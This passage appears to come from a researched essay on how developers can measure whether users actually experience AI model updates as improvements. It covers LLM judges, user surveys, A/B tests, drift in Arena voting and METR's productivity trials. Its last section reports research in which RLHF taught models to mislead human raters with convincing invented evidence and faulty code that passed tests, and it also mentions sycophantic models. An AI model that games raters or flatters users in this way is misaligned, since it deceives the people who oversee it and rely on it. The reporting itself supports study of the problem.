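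A Llama 3 model trained this way was compared with one trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4's preferences. The model trained on users' feedback won 45.5% of comparisons and lost 38.8% without the checklist, and won 50.8% with it. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators in 57% of checklist-guided comparisons, while the annotators agreed with one another in 63%. None of these annotators had written the original requests, so their agreement doesn't show that the summaries were right.

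The method risks circularity because the same model interprets the complaint, writes a reply to fit that interpretation, and later judges replies using the same kind of interpretation. If GPT-4o often misread requests for shorter answers as requests for simpler ones, training would produce simpler answers and the test would score them highly. Testing with different users doesn't prevent this.

Some of the improvement also appeared on standard tests without checklists. The length-adjusted win rate of another small model, Phi 3, rose from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2. But training on UltraFeedback instead raised it to 32.5%, so most of this gain did not depend on users' feedback.

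A judge can seem more accurate than it is when it is tested against labels made with the same checklist it uses. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could identify medical answers that left out information a patient needs. The measure was AUC, the chance that a judge scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one dataset, GPT-4.1 had decided which answers were complete by applying a checklist that doctors wrote for each question. Judges that used the same checklists reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93, which the researchers discounted as circular. In a second dataset, doctors had assessed the answers themselves, and judges that used model-written checklists had an AUC of 0.50 or 0.51.

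Newer methods still use checklists. In *Conv-to-Bench*, Dos Santos, Castro and colleagues (2026) turned 387 programming requests from real conversations into 2,851 yes-or-no requirements. Their main judge agreed well with experts about whether answers met these requirements (kappa = 0.705). But only 256 of the requirements came from users' feedback, and the researchers concluded that users' instructions were a more reliable basis for a test. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) describes a method that turns users' replies into rules, revises answers to follow them, and has a model judge answers against the extracted rules, which creates a similar risk of circularity.

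A developer could reduce that risk by showing the judge the user's own words instead of a summary. Li and colleagues warn that related models can share blind spots, so it would also help to have one model write the checklist and a model from a different family apply it.

### Do judges agree with experts?

Even with a checklist of what a user wanted, a judge may lack the knowledge to assess the answer. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. For each of 25 questions per field, GPT-4 and that field's experts chose between an answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5. The researchers also tried telling GPT-4 to act as an expert, and later gave the same questions to ten lay people per field.

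| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Ordinary judge with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge acting as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Ordinary judge with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| Judge acting as an expert, with lay people | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4's choices were closer to lay people's than to experts', perhaps because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences. It often treated more detail as greater clarity, whereas psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm a client. When GPT-4 acted as an expert, its choices moved slightly towards the experts' and away from the lay people's. But all of GPT-4's percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests that each question counted once. If so, the expert role changed the result by only one question in each field.

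Later studies of healthcare often report higher agreement. Li and colleagues reviewed 134 of them, and in the 13 that gave a rate of agreement with experts, it ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Rates tended to be higher for well-defined tasks with explicit scoring rules. For counselling, where the criteria are more subjective, the rate was 73%. Agreement also depends on which experts the judge is compared with. One judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases, but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

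Newer models can still fail on a difficult task. In the study by DeLucia and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini was the best judge at finding incomplete medical answers, but its AUC was at most 0.66 excluding the circular test. With any of the judges, doctors would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. When a judge and a doctor both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case about exercise in pregnancy, the doctor wanted a warning about weights that might fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged a missing warning about conditions such as preeclampsia. A developer who added only the warning the judge flagged would not have fixed the problem the doctor found.

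*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on which of two research reports was better 68% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with each other (58%). This can happen when a judge predicts the majority view well. If 70% of experts favour one report in every pair, two random experts will agree 58% of the time, and a judge that always picks the favourite will agree with an expert 70% of the time. By that standard, GPT-5.5's 68% was close to the maximum, although the test used only ten pairs of reports.

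### Do judges agree with the users themselves?

Researchers usually test an automated judge by comparing it with outside raters, even when the question is what a particular user would like. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine graduate students read a description of a user and chose the answer that suited that person better. The judge agreed with the majority's choice 90% of the time. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) asked paid raters which of two systems a user would find more satisfying. The raters agreed with the automated judges in 59% of cases and with one another in 47%. In both studies, the raters and the judges had to guess what someone else would prefer.

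*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes MyScholarQA, a tool that reads papers a researcher has chosen, infers that person's interests, and writes reports to suit them. The tool did well in tests with simulated users and automated judges, but when 21 researchers tried it in 90-minute interviews, they revealed nine kinds of flaw that those tests had missed. For example, some of the profiles it inferred overstated the user's expertise, and some suggestions strayed from the user's question.

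When Balepur and colleagues had automated judges predict these users' satisfaction, none did better than always guessing the most common rating. That guess is hard to beat when most users are satisfied, as they were with 73% of the tool's output, and 21 people is a small sample. The judges also had to predict satisfaction with a single output, which may be harder than choosing between two. Even so, a developer who has tested a judge only against outside raters can't assume it will detect what users consider an improvement, and needs ratings from the users themselves to find out.

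## How can improvement be measured from the user's own side?

Developers can ask users to choose between two answers, rate a finished task, or say whether the product has improved. They can also watch what users do or write next. Most of these methods take more effort than paying someone to read finished conversations, so it matters how well an outside reader can stand in for the user.

### How far outside ratings differ from first-person ratings

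*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) introduced a framework called HALIE. It sorts measurements by whether they cover the final output or the whole process, whether the user or an outsider makes them, and whether they concern quality or personal preference. These distinctions give eight combinations. Ordinary benchmarks covered one of them, an outsider's judgment of the final output's quality.

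The researchers collected 1,015 sessions in which crowdworkers did one of five tasks with one of four language models, all now obsolete. In one task, workers corrected the models' summaries of news articles. Other crowdworkers then rated some of the uncorrected summaries.

| | TextDavinci | TextBabbage |
|---|---|---|
| Users: helpfulness, out of 5 | 4.20 | 3.40 |
| Users: words changed per summary | 12.4 | 16.3 |
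| Outsiders: summaries consistent with the article | 65% | 89% |
| Outsiders: relevance, out of 5 | 4.07 | 4.15 |

TextBabbage, the smaller model, copied long stretches of the article. Copied text rarely contradicts its source, so outsiders rated it well, but users had more to rewrite. With only 20 sessions per model, the difference in helpfulness between these two models was not statistically significant, although the difference in editing was. The result shows that a common test of summaries missed what users needed. Because users and outsiders answered different questions, it doesn't show that they would disagree if asked the same one.

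In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) asked users and outsiders the same questions. Crowdworkers held 314 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 and rated each one. Three outsiders then read 96 of the conversations and rated them as if they had been the user. The correlation between how much users liked a conversation and the outsiders' average rating was 0.35 for conversations about facts and 0.14, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for conversations about an emotional experience.

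In one conversation about taxes, the user gave the chatbot 2 out of 5 for matching their style, while outsiders gave it an average of 4.33. The user had started formally and drifted towards the chatbot's casual tone. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user remembered having to adapt, whereas the outsiders noticed that the two styles ended up alike.

Some of the mismatch is noise, because the three outsiders agreed so little with one another (below 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) that even their average is unreliable. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) reports a similar problem, with a reliability of 0.30 for one outsider's rating of satisfaction and 0.69 for the average of several. Adding raters makes the average steadier, but they could be agreeing on a feeling the user never had. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*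 (2025), outsiders labelled the emotions in customer-service messages, and their agreement with the writers' own reports was only 0.21.

In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) tested whether outsiders could predict users' choices instead of their ratings. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with language models on topics such as money and friendship. After each conversation, they compared the model's reply at every turn with a revised reply and one they had written themselves. Three outsiders tried to predict these choices for seven of the conversations. The worst was right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and the best 72%. The best of eleven language models reached 65% across all 200 conversations, while five models' rankings of the replies were, on average, slightly negatively correlated with the participants'. The outsiders' results come from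 a very small pilot, and predicting whether people prefer their own words is different from predicting which of two models they prefer.

Errors about individual users matter less to a developer who wants only an average, because they can cancel out. But they won't cancel out if outsiders consistently favour one model, as they apparently did in the summary task. The developer has to ask some users to find out whether this has happened.

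### Blind choice on the user's own prompt

In a blind side-by-side test, a user compares two unlabelled answers to a request from their own work. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes such a test inside a chat application. The user can choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad", and the conversation continues from the preferred answer.

Asking users to choose between two models' answers to their own request captures what they actually need. Because both models answer the same request, differences between easy and hard prompts or lenient and strict users have little effect on the comparison. The method doesn't measure what happens after the choice, including whether the answer proved right. It also can't show how a model behaves over a long conversation, since both answers follow the same history. The developer pays to generate two answers, and the user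 has to read both.

Scale AI reveals the models' names after each choice. That makes the test more fun, but a user who learns to recognise one model's style is no longer choosing blind. A developer comparing two versions of its own model would do better to keep the names hidden until the study ends.

Choices are also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose which of two answers they would prefer to receive. Ten of them repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and chose the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones.

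Suppose each choice matches a person's settled preference with probability q, and mistakes on the two occasions are independent. The two choices then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 68% when q is 80%. If people's settled preferences favour the new model 55% of the time, the test will report

0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45% = 53%

so noise makes a real improvement look smaller. Ten people are too few to fix the size of this effect, and some may have changed their minds for good reasons.

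### Random assignment with later outcomes

An A/B test can detect effects that build up slowly and that nobody would mention when judging a single answer. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, people normally preferred to take a problem to friends or family rather than to an AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one.

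Behaviour is often hard to interpret, as with Meta's goodbyes, so a developer may want to add questions about users' lives or work. The test needs many more people, because each person sees only one model and people differ in how they rate anything.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, give an idea of the sample sizes needed. They randomly assigned 992 people to a chatbot without personalisation or to one of two personalised versions, and had them discuss relationships with it for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They had aimed for 380 people per group, which would give them at least a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a random person in the higher-scoring group scores above a random person in the other group about 58% of the time. If that figure were 53%, they would have needed about 1,400 people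 per group to have even an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Sessions took 26 minutes on average, including the daily survey. At $20 an hour plus a $4 bonus, each person cost about $47 and the whole group about $47,000, excluding the intake survey. A company with millions of users can run the same comparison without paying anyone, but only for outcomes it can observe in its product or persuade people to report.

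### Ratings after a task

A rating at the end of a task covers the whole experience, including failed attempts. Lee and colleagues asked 350 crowdworkers to spend about half an hour solving crossword puzzles with a model's help and then rate how helpful it had been.

| | Helpfulness, out of 5 | Letters correct |
|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 3.14 | 63% |
| TextBabbage | 2.27 | 47% |
| Jumbo | 2.20 | 56% |
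| Davinci | 1.92 | 55% |

Users of TextBabbage got the fewest letters right but rated their model no worse than users of Jumbo or Davinci rated theirs. On one of the five puzzles, TextDavinci's users were significantly less accurate than other users but more likely to call the model helpful. When a task has a result that can be checked, a developer should therefore record that result as well as the rating.

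Many results of a chatbot's help become clear only later. *RLHS* (2025) describes an experiment in which 200 people used a chatbot to shop for products that had to meet a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Half used a model trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained on feedback from evaluators who had seen a simulated outcome. Participants first rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

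| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The first rating showed no difference between the models, and the second showed a large one. The purchases were imaginary and the chatbot's replies were written in advance, so real shoppers might have been more careful. Because the second rating came right after the first, the change was due to learning the outcome. A follow-up survey should therefore wait until people know whether the answer worked. The main difficulty is keeping in touch with them, since some won't reply.

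### Satisfaction inferred from the next message

Few people answer surveys, and Liu and colleagues note that asking for feedback can be disruptive. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) reports a typical case from customer service, in which customers chose to rate 537 sessions and left 8,343 unrated. A language model can score every session by reading its transcript.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) measured user satisfaction with OpenAI's chatbot in a sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. An automated classifier labelled each interaction good, bad or unknown, based on whether the user expressed satisfaction in their next message, if there was one. "Thanks, that fixed it" would presumably count as good and "no, I meant the other file" as bad.

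Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. Excluding interactions whose quality was unknown, the share of good ones rose from about 75% to at least 80%. The ratio of good to bad interactions was above seven for conversations in which people expressed themselves, 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media.

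This trend may reflect better models, but the topics and the users were changing too. The differences between topics suggest that a switch from technical help to self-expression would explain all the improvement only if roughly a third of the classified messages had switched. Self-expression was a small share of use, so such a shift can't explain much of the trend. A change in the users could explain more. ChatGPT was spreading quickly to new countries and new kinds of people, who may have been more polite, easier to please, or better at choosing tasks that suit a chatbot. The period also includes the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, and a warmer model may get more thanks for the same quality of help.

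OpenAI could separate these explanations by following the same users over time or by applying the classifier to users in an A/B test. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because OpenAI did not disclose the classifier's instructions. The method also provides no data when someone leaves without replying, whether they got what they wanted or gave up.

Users can also sound satisfied because they haven't noticed a failure. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people read 150 conversations between AI agents and simulated customers and rated how satisfied the customer seemed. A program checked whether the agent had completed the task. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations that the readers rated satisfied, almost the same as the 57.3% in the whole sample. Two automated judges' ratings correlated closely with the readers' ratings, at about 0.83 and 0.85, so judging satisfaction more accurately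 would have done little to reveal the failures.

Once a company has the conversations, running a classifier on them is the cheapest method per user. The less visible drawbacks are that a machine reads users' personal messages, which raises privacy concerns, and that people must label conversations to check the classifier.

### Asking whether the model has got better

The most direct way to learn whether users perceive an improvement is to ask them. Their answers to a question such as "Has the assistant got better or worse for you since last month?" can reveal a broken routine or a missing feature that no comparison of single responses would show. The question is easy to ask, but users have to compare today's model with their memory of the earlier one, and their answers may be influenced by having read that a new version is out.

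Lee and colleagues could compare what users said about improvement with how much they edited. In the summary task, each model received the user's earlier corrections as examples, so it could improve. Over the course of ten summaries, TextDavinci's users needed to edit less, while TextBabbage's users needed to edit more. When asked whether the assistant had improved, TextDavinci's users gave an average rating of 2.60 out of 5, and TextBabbage's users gave 2.15. The ratings differed in the same direction as the editing, but with 20 sessions per model, the difference in ratings could easily be due to chance.

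Users' ratings can also change because they get used to a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues found that how competent and useful people thought the chatbot was, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. A developer who surveyed the same people before and after launching a personalised version could have credited personalisation with an effect that five days of use would have produced anyway.

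Researchers can ask users with the new version whether the model has improved, and ask the same of users whose model has not changed. If 40% of the first group and 30% of the second say it has improved, the update accounts for only about 10 of the 40 percentage points. Neither group should know whether it received the update.

### Measuring one person's preferences

These methods usually produce an average, which can hide the users for whom an update made things worse. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used 115,396 votes on English prompts from Arena to estimate how much users' tastes differ. They measured thirteen features of each answer, including its length, tone, tables, emoji and links, and had a language model score its factual accuracy from 0 to 10.

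Unlike an ordinary reward model's score, the value of an answer here depends on the user, i:

V(i, answer) = (i's tastes) × (features of the answer) − (i's weight on accuracy) × (loss from inaccuracy) + (effects of the model that wrote it)

The gap between two answers' values determines the probability of choosing one over the other, using the same formula as reward models. A user's tastes also vary with the prompt, because someone who likes long explanations may still want a short answer to a simple question.

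Accuracy had the largest effect on choices. An average user would choose an answer scored 7 for accuracy over a similar one scored 3 about 73% of the time, but would choose one with a perfect score over one scored 7 only 57% of the time. Tastes in style varied widely. The average user would prefer an answer with a table to an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but an estimated 42% of users tend to prefer the one without it. An update that added tables everywhere would therefore win on average while giving those users answers they like less.

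Fradkin and colleagues then simulated 1,000 users and had a program choose, for each user, one of ten models' answers to the same prompt. They compared this with giving every user the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten models for the average user.

| What the program knows | Predicted win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average benchmark score of the chosen models |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt and the answers | 54% | 68 |
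| The prompt, the answers and the user's tastes | 65% | 63 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70 on the benchmark index, so the program with information about the user did best while choosing models that scored worse on standard tests. A developer who judged an update by benchmarks alone could reject a change that most users would welcome.

These win rates are the preference model's predictions, and no real user voted on the program's choices. Part of the gain comes from having ten answers to choose from. When the program knew the user's tastes and chose among ten answers from Gemini alone, its predicted win rate was already 61%.

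In practice, a company would have to learn each person's tastes. In the simulation, 10 choices per user closed 29% of the gap between the two programs, and 40 choices closed 58%, which gave a win rate of 60%. The simulation assumes that a person's tastes stay the same from one prompt to the next. Arena links only some votes to the same voter, so Fradkin and colleagues could not separate lasting differences between people from changes in one person's mood. People who reverse a third of their choices within three days may have less stable tastes than the simulation assumes. Arena's voters are also not typical of the public.

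### A protocol that a team could run

A developer who wants to know whether users will find a new version better than the old one could combine several of these methods in a study of moderate size.

1. Draw a random sample of active users, including those who never leave feedback, and pay them to take part. Decide in advance that the main result will be the new version's win rate among decisive comparisons, meaning those in which the user picks a winner.

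2. Over two weeks, select some of each person's own prompts at random and show both versions' answers, unnamed and in random order. Offer the same four options as Scale AI. Use at most one prompt per conversation, so that an earlier choice doesn't affect the next comparison. Ask for a sentence on what the answer is for.

3. A week after each choice, show the person the same prompt and answers again, with the order reversed. Ask whether they used the answer and whether it worked, then ask them to choose again.

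4. Meanwhile, give experts a random sample of the same pairs, with the users' permission and the note on purpose. The experts choose without knowing which version wrote which answer or what the user chose, and mark factual errors separately.

The number of comparisons depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Take a true win rate of 53%, a 5% risk of a false alarm when users have no preference (two-sided), and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The corresponding multipliers from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.842, so

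n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.53 × 0.47))² / (0.53 − 0.50)²

n = (0.980 + 0.420)² / 0.0009 ≈ 2,180

or about 2,200 decisive comparisons, if each comes from a different person. Because choices by one person tend to resemble each other, the total has to grow by the same factor that applied to Meta's heart reactions. With five decisive comparisons per user and an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.1, that is

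1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4

2,180 × 1.4 ≈ 3,050 comparisons, from 3,050 / 5 = 610 users

| Decisive comparisons per user | Total needed | Users needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,180 | 2,180 |
| 5 | 3,050 | 610 |
| 10 | 4,140 | 414 |
| 20 | 6,320 | 316 |

Asking more of each person soon brings little benefit. Going from 10 to 20 comparisons doubles everyone's work and saves fewer than 100 users.

Some comparisons will have no winner. In the Arena data that Fradkin and colleagues used, 17% of votes were ties and 15% were "both bad", so only 68% picked a winner. At that rate the team would need about 3,050 / 0.68 ≈ 4,490 comparisons, or between seven and eight per user. Two versions of one model may tie more often than two models from different companies, so the team should run a small pilot first. The pilot would also give a better estimate of ρ than the assumed 0.1. If ρ were 0.2, the study would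 need about 785 users.

If each person spends half an hour on the study, including the follow-up, 610 people would cost about $6,100 at the rate Akbulut and colleagues paid. The team should recruit more than 610, because some will drop out.

### Reading the results

A win rate of 53% would not mean that nearly everyone finds the new version slightly better. With ρ = 0.1, users' personal win rates have a standard deviation of

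√(0.1 × 0.53 × 0.47) ≈ 0.16

If users' rates of preferring the new version follow a normal distribution, about 42% of users still choose the old version more often than the new one. Five choices per user are too few to identify those people reliably, but the team could look for groups among them, such as programmers or people who write in another language. It could also keep the old version available for a while.

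Many people will choose differently in the follow-up, and the team should look at the direction of the changes. Suppose 1,000 comparisons get a decisive answer both times, and 320 of the choices change. If 160 move each way, the changes are probably noise and the win rate stays the same. If 190 move from the new version to the old and 130 move the other way, the new version's win rate falls by six percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The answers to "did it work?" may explain the drop.

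For the expert check, 400 pairs would estimate the experts' win rate to within about five points. If two experts spend five minutes each on every pair, that takes 67 hours. Imagine these results:

| | Experts prefer new | Experts prefer old |
|---|---|---|
| User prefers new | 130 | 82 |
| User prefers old | 60 | 128 |

The new answers' win rate is 53% among users and 47.5% among experts. This gap could still be chance, because it depends only on the 142 pairs where the two groups disagree. Only the user preferred the new answer in 82 of these pairs, and only the expert did in the other 60. The 82 pairs are still worth reading. If the experts found factual errors in most of those answers, the team could show the users the corrections and let them choose again. If the experts merely disliked the tone, the users' choices should stand.

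## Why can felt improvement differ from real improvement?

A blind comparison on users' own prompts shows which version they prefer today, but not whether they are better off than a year ago. Users' impressions are a weak guide to that. People can overlook a real gain because they have come to expect more, or feel a gain when nothing useful has changed.

### Rising standards on Arena

Users complain that almost every popular AI model has "got dumber". Sometimes the company has changed the model, but users may also have become harder to please. To separate these explanations, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used votes from Arena, where people compare two answers and can reject both as bad. They kept only votes on models that stay fixed, either because the company publishes a dated version that it promises not to alter or because anyone can download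 the weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. Across the fourteen pairs with at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair.

Voters' preferences between the two models were steadier. In 2024, the stronger model won 66.5% of the votes that picked a winner, with no clear trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The stronger model's share had fallen by up to nine points during 2023, but few people voted then, and only on a small set of early models.

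Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. A voter sees answers of quality q(A) and q(B) and has a threshold r, the lowest quality they will accept. The voter rejects both answers if

max(q(A), q(B)) < r

and otherwise picks the better one. A higher threshold leads to more rejections without changing which answer is better. If the quality of the better answer follows a normal distribution, the rise from 15.5% to 23.3% means that the threshold went up by about 0.29 standard deviations. The votes would look the same if the threshold had stayed put and voters had begun to notice more faults. Chen and colleagues call people pickier in both cases, and their data can't separate the two.

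### Did something other than the voters change?

More rejections could also result from harder questions, unannounced changes to the models, a redesigned website or a different group of voters. Chen and colleagues tested each of these explanations.

| Possible cause | Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in points |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | All, adjusted for language, code, mathematics and difficulty | 1.63 |
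| Different prompts | Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Altered models | Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Altered models | Models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 |
| Altered website | Votes cast between one change to the page and the next | 1.03 |
| New voters | The same voter over time | 1.90 |
| New voters | The same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |

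The rise persisted in every test. People who arrived later were also harsher on their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived, so they probably brought higher standards from using AI elsewhere. Encountering a strong model once did not make people harsher in their next vote, which suggests that standards shift gradually.

Arena identifies voters by network address, which weakens the evidence about individual voters. One address may cover a whole office, and one person may vote from several addresses. Only 6% of the voter identifiers had votes spanning at least a month, though they cast 29% of the votes. People may also have asked harder questions in ways the difficulty labels missed, which can't be checked because the data contain no prompt text. Harder questions are unlikely to be the full explanation, given the rise on easy prompts.

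The cause of the higher standards is also uncertain. Models on Arena improved at an almost constant rate, so any other influence that grew over the same months would fit the data equally well. The data end in August 2024, and standards may have risen faster or levelled off since then. Arena's voters are also not typical users.

The effect was large enough to hide more than a year of progress from anyone who tracked only how often voters rejected both answers. Judging by the votes, an average model on Arena in August 2024 would score about 78% against an average model from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end.

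### Correcting for the drift

Because the drift was similar for all models, Chen and colleagues could use some models to correct the figures for others. For each of 18 frozen models with many votes, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted that drift from the model's own results. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 appeared to be getting significantly worse, and rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. Afterwards, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, and only three models still had a significant rise. The correction removes any shared drift, including drift from harder prompts, so its success doesn't prove that the voters changed.

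A developer who surveys users before and after an update needs a similar reference. Suppose 20% of users call the assistant's answers unacceptable in January and 18% do so in July, after an update. A small random group has kept the January version, and in that group the share has risen from 20% to 30%. The change due to the update is

(18 − 20) − (30 − 20) = −12 points

A survey without the second group would show only a 2-point improvement. The 10-point rise in the reference group is invented and matches six months of change at Arena's rate, though users of an ordinary product may become pickier more slowly.

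Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the corrected and uncorrected figures, because some of the drift may reflect real needs. Someone who now relies on an assistant for serious work has good reason to demand more from it. The corrected figure, 12 points, measures what the developer achieved, and the uncorrected figure, 2 points, measures how much more satisfied users are.

### Feeling faster while working slower

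The best-known evidence of the opposite error is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

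| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

A task that would have taken an hour without AI therefore took about 71 minutes with it, but the programmers' estimate implies 48.

The measured times came from the programmers' own reports for each task, so their records contradicted their overall impression. A programmer can record how long a task took but, having done it only once, has to guess how long it would have taken without AI. The programmers' final estimate was also close to their original forecast, so completing about 15 tasks each, roughly half of them with AI, had done little to correct their expectations.

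The study had only 16 participants, so the true effect could be anywhere from a 2% to a 39% slowdown. The misjudgement is more certain than the slowdown, because a 20% gain lies far outside that range. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming. The participants knew their code extremely well and worked to high standards, and fewer than half had used Cursor before.

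### Where the speed estimate stands now

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider its results unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers (with a range from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more).

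Both figures probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose AI saves 60% of the time on a fifth of tasks and 5% on the rest, and that all tasks would take equally long without it. The average saving is 16%, but if programmers withhold half of the tasks with the large saving, the trial will measure an average of 11%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Some programmers couldn't say how long a task had taken because they did other work while the AI was running.

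Programmers may be able to tell which tasks AI will speed up, even if they misjudge the size of the gain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a time saving of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Giving everyone the same task is one way to avoid the selection problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a finetuning script with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, they took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either one than alone. METR's trials therefore no longer provide a dependable figure for the total benefit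 of current AI. The slowdown from early 2025 no longer describes the effect of current tools, but it remains good evidence that people can misjudge their own speed.

People's estimates of their own gains are now much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimates for the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because people take on jobs that AI makes quick but that they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

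METR gives some reasons to doubt the higher claims. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people gave answers of ten times or more on at least two questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Excluding METR's own contacts, only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been the most likely to reply.

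A programmer can also be right to feel faster with AI while the employer gains less, because colleagues may have to spend more time checking the code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies and found that AI made coding more productive, but that only part of the gain reached the companies' software output. After companies adopted AI agents, colleagues spent longer reviewing code and asked for more revisions.

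Satisfaction does not always depend on speed. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers, 86% were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, although about 60% said it saved them less than an hour. They may have valued it for making work easier or more pleasant, and a developer who took their satisfaction as evidence of speed would misinterpret an honest answer.

Felt and measured improvement can also agree. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI tools cut the time spent on design tasks by 20% and participants rated the tasks 16% easier. Product managers got most of the gain. Professional designers, analysed separately, had no statistically significant saving overall, a result similar to METR's for experts working on familiar code.

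### Approval without correctness

In METR's trial, people misjudged their own work. Raters can also misjudge a model's work, and training might then teach the model to exploit their mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about long stories and programming problems. For the questions, they finetuned a small model against one of two reward models, one trained on Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar answers. For programming, they rewarded each program for passing its two easiest tests.

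Human raters then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, or ten minutes for each program. The researchers paid them more for correct judgements.

| | Change in approval, in points | Wrong outputs approved before finetuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward from similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

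Finetuning hardly changed the share of correct outputs. The finetuned model's wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. Raters spent at least as long on the new outputs as on the old ones, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors.

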